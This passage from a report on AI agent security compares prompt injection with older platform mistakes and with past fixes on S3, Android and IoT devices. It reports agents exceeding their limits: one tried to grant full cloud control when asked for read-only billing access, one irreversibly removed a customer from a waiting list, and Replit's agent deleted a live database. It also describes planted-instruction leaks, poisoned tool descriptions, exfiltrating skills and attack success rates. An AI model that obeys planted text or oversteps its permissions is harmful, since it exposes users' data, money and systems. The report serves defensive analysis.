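In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, planted instructions and a way to send data out. A leak like this one needs all three, but other kinds of harm need fewer. For example, an agent that can pay bills could lose money to a planted instruction without revealing anything private.

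The owner of a public repository cannot stop strangers from posting text in it, but can choose a narrower token. GitHub offers tokens that cover a single repository, and with one of those the attack would have revealed nothing private. The planted text caused the leak, but an old mistake, excess permission, determined how much the agent could leak. Because GitHub already offered the narrower token, that mistake was more the owner's than the platform's. However, commenters in the Hacker News discussion complained that GitHub's 20 to 30 separate permissions were so hard to combine that people gave up and created a token for everything.

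Beurer-Kellner replied in the same discussion that people want general-purpose agents and don't want to unlock repositories one by one. An owner may need the agent to work on private code later the same day, so the permission is excessive only while the agent is reading strangers' issues. Invariant Labs therefore proposed a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that allows an agent only one repository per session. This would have stopped the leak even with the broad token, but it would also stop an owner from copying code between two projects. Invariant Labs was selling software that enforces such rules.

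In August 2025, GitHub began checking for passwords and keys in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The check can block a common kind of theft, but it does not stop the agent from following planted instructions. It would probably have missed this leak, because a salary doesn't look like a password or key.

A narrower token would have been enough here because the task of reading public issues required no private data. The confused-deputy view is weaker for an assistant that answers email. Such an assistant has to read strangers' messages, search a private mailbox and send replies, so it needs every part of Willison's trifecta. Its owner can restrict whom it writes to or how far back it reads, which reduces the possible loss but leaves some risk. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

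The demonstration used only the researchers' own test repositories. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP, seems to present the same case as if it were a real attack on a developer. A tally of incidents based on that account would wrongly include the demonstration as a real theft.

### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions and skills

An attacker who controls an MCP server can plant instructions in a tool's description. The model sees every connected tool's description, so a poisoned one can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool, and can change how the agent uses another server's tools. Shen and colleagues point out that descriptions are free text that the protocol doesn't validate and most monitoring systems don't show. The GitHub demonstration used only trustworthy tools, so it didn't depend on this kind of tampering.

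Code scanners look for patterns such as a command that deletes files or a fragment of known malware. A plain-language request for an agent to delete files contains neither. A scanner that uses a language model can interpret the request, but it must then determine whether the request fits the tool's purpose.

Sometimes a skill's instructions and code look harmless separately, and the danger appears only when someone reads them together. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations that tells the agent to run a backup script after changing a file. The script sends the presentation to an outside server. Neither part looks suspicious alone, because making a backup is sensible and many legitimate programs upload files. The researchers' scanner translates written instructions into simple program steps, such as reading a file or sending it to a server, and connects them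 to the code, so it can trace a private file from the user's computer to the outside server. In tests with five language models, it caught an average of 95.2% of malicious skills.

A malicious skill is hard to classify because an agent is supposed to follow the skills its user installs. In Snyk's audit of ClawHub, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected prompt injection in 91% of the 76 skills they had confirmed as malicious. They define prompt injection as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose. But all 76 skills also contained malicious code patterns, and a review before publication could have caught them, so they still count as unchecked add-ons.

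A harmless skill can also expose an agent to prompt injection. The same audit flagged 17.7% of ClawHub's skills because they read third-party content, such as web pages and forum posts. An attacker can plant instructions in that content without changing the skill, so even a reviewer who read every line of the skill would not find them.

Shen and colleagues describe attacks through the text a model reads as a new class "with no direct equivalent in classical software security". That is fair for poisoned tool descriptions, but not for CVE-2025-6514, one of their two main examples. In that flaw, a malicious MCP server could send a specially written web address during sign-in to run commands on the user's computer. The fault was in mcp-remote, an ordinary program that connects clients to remote servers, and the attack worked without a model reading anything. This kind of command injection is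 an old mistake that programmers have long known how to prevent.

### Success rates in 2026

The company Gray Swan runs competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents, and it builds a benchmark from the attacks that work on many models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September, report results on this benchmark and on the companies' own tests.

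| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, per attempt | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's strongest adaptive attacker, coding, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87%, or 12.80% with added safeguards |
| Adaptive attacker, controlling a computer by its screen, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% |
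| Anthropic's browser test, per attempt | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, or 0% with added safeguards |

Attack success rates for the same model range from below 0.1% to more than half, depending on the attacker and the task. The benchmark can understate the risk because it uses a fixed set of attacks, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. The coding test was biased toward overstating the risk. Gray Swan had trained the adaptive attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, and it got 200 attempts at each, far more help than a real attacker would usually have.

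The added safeguards in the coding test check what the agent reads for planted instructions. They cut the attacker's success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the safeguards. They would help much more against an attacker who tries once than against one who can keep trying.

All the successful attacks in that test happened when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request. A separate safeguard against misuse for hacking had rerouted about 64% of the requests to that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but those requests may have been easier to resist, so this doesn't prove that the newer model is immune. Because the product name may be misleading, an investigator has to find out which model answered.

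The success rate of a single attempt is also not enough to calculate the risk from many. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts when the model controlled a computer through its screen. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach that level (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 79%). Attacks evidently succeed quickly on some tasks and almost never on others.

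Low success rates can still matter, because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.1% per attempt, about one agent in a thousand would follow the planted instruction. But test results are not the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes about OpenAI's earlier figures. The real probability also depends on how many attackers try and what the agent can reach.

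### Classifying an incident

Unlike a successful SQL injection, a successful prompt injection is not good evidence that a developer left out a known fix, because even well-defended products sometimes fail. An investigator should therefore make separate records of why the agent acted and why its action could do so much harm. If an agent pays a false invoice because someone planted an instruction in the invoice, the planted instruction is prompt injection. If the agent's job was only to file invoices, giving it permission to make payments was an old mistake and should be counted as a recurrence. If its job included paying them, the permission was necessary, and the investigator should check whether a known limit, such as a list of approved bank accounts, was missing.

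Telling an old mistake from a prompt injection requires a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. When Replit's agent deleted a live database, nobody had planted malicious instructions, but a log of only the agent's commands would look much the same after an attack. David C suggests keeping the model's full input and output along with its tool calls. Failed calls are also worth checking, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right.

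## Choosing fixes by their record on earlier platforms

No known fix removes prompt injection, but the older mistakes have fixes that companies and lawmakers have already tried on cloud services, phones and connected devices. Some worked much better than others, and their record can help a buyer decide what to require of an agent platform.

### Amazon's block on public storage

S3 buckets were always private until their owners opened them, but some owners did so by mistake. In 2018, twelve years after S3 launched, Amazon added Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any other setting that would make a bucket public. According to Amazon's *Advanced Notice* (2022), the block was on by default for buckets that customers created on Amazon's website, but not for those they created through their own programs.

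Amazon closed that gap in April 2023. AWS's *Heads-Up* explains that every new bucket now starts with the block on, and any attempt to make the bucket public fails until the owner removes the block. Amazon left existing buckets as they were.

The effect is hard to see in the totals. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, reported in *State of Cloud Security* that 79% of S3 buckets had the block, up from 73% a year earlier. But the share of buckets that were effectively public barely changed, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48%. If a blocked bucket cannot be public, public buckets rose from 5.6% of the unblocked ones (1.5 out of 27) to 7.0% (1.48 out of 21). The new blocks evidently went mostly to buckets that were private anyway.

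The block is still useful on a private bucket because it prevents a future mistake, a benefit that a count of public buckets doesn't measure. Many buckets are public on purpose, so the more important figure is the share of public buckets that hold private data. The security company Tenable put it at 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage in 2025, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*. Without an earlier figure from the same method, nobody can tell whether that is an improvement.

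Warning the owners of public buckets had a modest effect. People who search for open buckets sometimes leave a file to alert the owner, and *Stratosphere* (2023) counted 7,475 such messages in 4,769 public buckets. Buckets with a warning were 1.3 times as likely as others to become private or disappear. Making buckets private by default also protects owners who never read a warning.

Amazon's remedy for the Capital One theft shows how slow adoption can be when customers have to act. In November 2019, four months after the bank learned of the theft, Amazon released a version of its metadata service that resists the forged requests the intruder had used. Customers had to turn off the old version themselves. Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that six years later, about half of Amazon's virtual servers enforced the new version, and older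 servers were less likely to do so.

Agent software has some safe defaults. For example, OpenClaw's control panel accepts connections only from the owner's computer by default. But the quickest way to set up an MCP server still produces one without a login. Amazon's experience suggests changing this default soon, because the change wouldn't protect servers that are already running.

### What Android users did with permission requests

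Before 2015, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether the list protected users. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others choose and install apps in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group did not know that permissions existed.

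Only 3% of the survey respondents could correctly answer three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The questions were hard enough that the researchers initially had the wrong answer to one about the camera. After writing it, they discovered that any app could view and change the phone's photos without any permission. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe canceling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect others by writing reviews.

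Android 6, released in October 2015, replaced the list with individual requests. An app now asked for access to the user's location when it first needed it, and the user could refuse and still keep the app. Apps written for older versions of Android could still get all their permissions at installation, and Google's store accepted new apps of this kind until August 2018.

The new requests gave users a choice that at least some of them used. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs using In-context Surveys*, followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84% of requests. The requests they refused may not all have been the right ones to refuse, but under the old system they could not have refused any without giving up the app.

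### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents started out with many more permission prompts than Android. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the product's original default was to ask before running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) or changing any file.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers thought they were in a general coding study, and once per session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

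The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Data on ordinary users' settings support the same conclusion. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time turned off the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

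People seem to pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. When Claude presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected 39% of the plans, although many may have done so because they disliked the approach rather than saw a danger.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. Since 14 August 2026 it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and missed only 6 that the testers caught.

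Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which a person approved each step, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their habits or work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. The checker missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

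In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch. A check like this can stop an agent from granting too much access, but it does not narrow a token that is already too broad.

A buyer should therefore put little weight on a promise that "the user approves every action". Narrow tokens and automatic checks should control most actions, with a person deciding only a few important ones, such as whether to send a payment.

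### Screening in Android's app store

Google announced a screening system called Bouncer in February 2012, a little over three years after opening Android Market. Bouncer compared apps with known malware and ran each one on a simulated phone to see what it did. Google said downloads of potentially malicious apps fell 40% between the first and second halves of 2011. It did not publish the underlying counts, so outsiders could not check how much of the fall was due to Bouncer.

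Within months, the security researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller found a way around Bouncer. They submitted an app that let them look around the simulated phone while Bouncer was testing it. The phone had features that set it apart from a real one, including an almost empty address book, so a malicious app could detect the test and avoid doing anything harmful until it reached a real user.

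Screening is therefore a useful filter. ClawHub has used it since February 2026, with the same weakness against attacks that delay their malicious behavior until after screening. Agent marketplaces have been slower to copy Google's practice of remotely deleting malicious apps that passed screening.

### Bans on default passwords

California's law on connected devices took effect on 1 January 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside its local network, the manufacturer must give each unit its own password or make the owner set a new one before first use. Britain banned shared and easily guessed passwords in consumer devices from 29 April 2024. Manufacturers there must also say how long they will provide security updates, and they can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

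There is little evidence that the bans on shared default passwords worked. They apply to new devices and do nothing about cameras already installed. Attack logs cannot measure their effect, because attackers will keep trying factory passwords as long as some old devices accept them. A better test would be to buy a sample of new devices every year and count how many share a password. Until someone does this, the case for the bans rests on the reasoning that Mirai's list of 62 logins would be useless against devices that each had a different password.

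Both laws concern physical products, so neither covers agent software, and the secret that ServiceNow used for every customer would not have broken either one. But developers can follow the same rule in new software with little effort, and a buyer can write it into a contract and check it by comparing two installations.

### Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers agents

The Cyber Resilience Act is the law most likely to affect agents because it applies to software as well as devices. It entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable, manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027.

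The later duties matter more for the old mistakes. The Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced at cyberresilienceact.eu, requires products to have a "secure by default configuration" and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. A product with a shared secret or a missing login would probably not meet those requirements. A manufacturer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

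The reporting duty covers products that were already on the market (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but vendors must report only severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. AIR published Plugin4Shell six days after the duty began. Nobody had found an attack that used the flaw, so the flaw alone did not require the four vendors to report anything. Reports go to government response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to customers.

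Whether the law covers a particular agent product depends largely on where the software runs and whether anyone makes money from it. The Commission published guidance on this on 27 July 2026. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that software counts as a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, and names browser extensions as an example. A service that users only reach over the internet does not count, unless it supports the functions of such a product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds the rules for free, open-source software. Applied to agents, these rules suggest the following:

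| Software | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Desktop agent or local MCP server that a company sells | Covered |
| Remote MCP server that customers only connect to | Not covered by itself |
| Remote server that the maker of an installed product runs, and that the product needs | Covered as part of the product |
| Free, open-source server from an individual who earns nothing from it | Not covered |
| Free, open-source version of a server that a company also sells | Lighter duties |
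| Free, open-source server that a company uses to make money from another service | Possibly covered in full |

Skills are harder to classify, because a folder of written instructions may not count as software. The guidance is also not legally binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

On this reading, the law would not cover much of what researchers have found wrong with agent tools, including many remote servers without a login and most free skills on ClawHub. Where the law does apply, an outside body may never inspect the product. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* notes that the manufacturers of most products certify their own compliance, and those products would probably include ordinary agents.

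### Official advice on agents in 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. This joint guidance comes from six government agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the US National Security Agency and Britain's NCSC. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026.

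Much of the detail consists of familiar remedies. Each agent should have its own identity and keys. Software should check an agent's permissions at every action, because a check made at startup may be out of date by the time the agent acts. Agents should call only tools and versions on an approved list. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments.

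The agencies want organizations to manage agents within their existing security programs, not treat AI security as a separate discipline, which fits the view that many of the problems are old. Their advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks is harder to follow, since they begin the same document by observing that agents increasingly work in critical infrastructure and defense. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, after an agent trying to get what its user had asked for removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

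In the United States, the standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering security, identity and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). By late June it was still drafting its recommended security controls, and a discussion paper on how agents should identify themselves had drawn more than 200 comments (Vaughan, *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

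This advice is binding on a private company only if a regulator or a contract makes it so. The Cyber Resilience Act is binding, as are general laws such as the EU's data protection rules, which apply to a leak of personal data by a company's AI agent as they do to any other leak.

### Years from launch to fix

Supporters of agent platforms can point out that their fixes have arrived within months, whereas earlier platforms took years.

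| Platform and launch | Fix | Time until available | Time until default or compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, March 2006 | Block on public access | 12 years | 17 years, for new buckets |
| Amazon virtual servers, August 2006 | Safer metadata service | 13 years | About half of servers enforced it after 19 years |
| Android Market, October 2008 | Screening | 3 years | 3 years |
| Android Market, October 2008 | Individual permission requests | 7 years | 10 years, for new apps |
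| Network cameras, 1996 | A separate password for each unit | Possible from the start | 24 years in California, 28 in Britain |
| MCP, November 2024 | Standard login procedure | 4 months | Still optional after two years |
| Agent skills, October 2025 | Screening on ClawHub | 4 months | 4 months |
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Automatic check of each action | 13 months | 18 months, on some plans |

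The starting dates affect the result. Connected devices had no single launch, so the table counts from 1996, when the Swedish company Axis sold the first network camera. Counting from Mirai's appearance in 2016 would cut California's delay from 24 years to about three.

Even so, agent platforms have clearly been quicker to publish fixes. This is weaker evidence of learning than it appears, because they had little to invent. MCP's login procedure builds on a version of OAuth from 2012. Google had to work out how to screen phone apps, whereas ClawHub could send its skills to an existing service. A platform that had learned from its predecessors would have launched with these protections.

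Publishing a fix also doesn't ensure that people use it. More than a year after MCP gained a standard login, about two in five of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found still had none. Adoption may have been slower at Amazon, where about half of virtual servers enforced the safer metadata service after six years, but many of Amazon's customers had to change servers that were already running. MCP was only four months old when its login procedure appeared, so most of the servers in the count were probably built afterward, by developers who could have included it from the start.

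Measuring delays in calendar time also makes fast-growing platforms look better than they are. On a platform that grows as fast as OpenClaw did, a four-month delay can leave more people unprotected than a delay of several years on a slower-growing one.

Agent platforms therefore publish fixes faster than earlier platforms did, but it is not clear that the fixes are put to use faster. A fix spread quickly when a company applied it for everyone, as ClawHub did with screening, and slowly when each developer had to add it.

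### Why fixes come late

The best-known explanation comes from Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he argued that many security failures come from incentives more than from a lack of technical knowledge. People protect a system poorly if someone else bears the loss when it fails.

His example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove the customer wrong. British banks could usually insist that the customer was mistaken or lying. Despite this apparent advantage, they suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that complaints would be rejected became careless. Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people will pay for software to protect their own computer but not to stop it from attacking others. Mirai fits this well,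 since the owner of a hijacked camera hardly noticed and the manufacturer had already been paid.

A simpler explanation is that new platforms attract new developers, who have not lived through the earlier failures and do not know the remedies. Wendy Nather was describing this at Black Hat when she spoke of newcomers repeating old mistakes.

A third view is that delaying security can be reasonable, because every login and permission request drives some users away from a new platform, and its security helps no one if nobody uses it. Anderson noted that a company in a market that rewards early growth acts rationally if it ships first and adds security later, but he was explaining why this benefits the company. Calling the delay reasonable for everyone requires evidence that users gained more from the early release than they lost through weak security.

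The three explanations lead to different remedies. If Anderson is right, contracts and laws should make whoever chooses the defaults pay for the losses. If the cause is inexperience, the remedies are training, checklists and better examples to copy. If the cause is friction, the best remedy is to make the safe choice as easy as the unsafe one.

### Which explanation fits the agent record

If inexperience caused these mistakes, established companies would avoid them and newcomers would correct them once someone explained. Moltbook fits this explanation, since its founder had written none of the code and his team closed the database within hours of hearing about the problem. But ServiceNow and the makers of the four coding agents that failed to verify pinned plugins employ experienced security engineers, and they still shipped products without protections that had been standard for years. A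 large company can assign an inexperienced team to a new product, but the remedy then is an internal review rather than more public advice.

A wish for adoption could explain why platforms delay protections that inconvenience users, but not why they leave out protections that don't. MCP's optional login and the broad tokens that people give their agents fit this explanation. So does auto mode, which Anthropic made the default once it could offer more safety with fewer interruptions. Teams that used it also completed about 25% more code changes, by the company's count. Two other omissions don't fit, because verifying a plugin's fingerprint took one line of code and would have inconvenienced almost nobody, and separate secrets for ServiceNow's customers would have added little work.

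Mistakes made for the sake of speed may also be hard to repair later. Sehgal of P0 Security warns in TechNadu that access decisions made for speed "tend to become permanent", and Amazon's old buckets and servers are evidence for this.

If Anderson is right, people will avoid mistakes that cost them money and neglect those that harm others. Working keys in skills are a rough test of this, because the author usually pays when they are misused. Such keys are rare, while excess permissions and open servers, which put other people's data at risk, are far more common. But incentives work only on people who know about the risk, and many developers of the early Android apps left keys in the code that could have cost them money.

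Anthropic's quick fix for Plugin4Shell also fits poorly with a strict version of Anderson's argument, since Anthropic's users would have borne most of the loss. Concern for its reputation may be enough to make a company act when a researcher is about to publish. Anthropic did not announce the flaw to those users, which is closer to what one would expect from Anderson's argument.

His explanation accounts for more of the agent record than the others do, especially why many developers leave out fixes that already exist. But inexperience also helps explain Moltbook, and friction helps explain why logins remain optional. The Cyber Resilience Act may soon allow a cleaner test of these explanations. From December 2027, companies that sell installed agents in the EU will risk fines for insecure defaults, but the law won't cover many remote servers and free skills. The installed products should improve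 more than the rest if incentives are the main cause, but if the main cause is inexperience, both groups should improve at about the same pace because developers in both will be learning.
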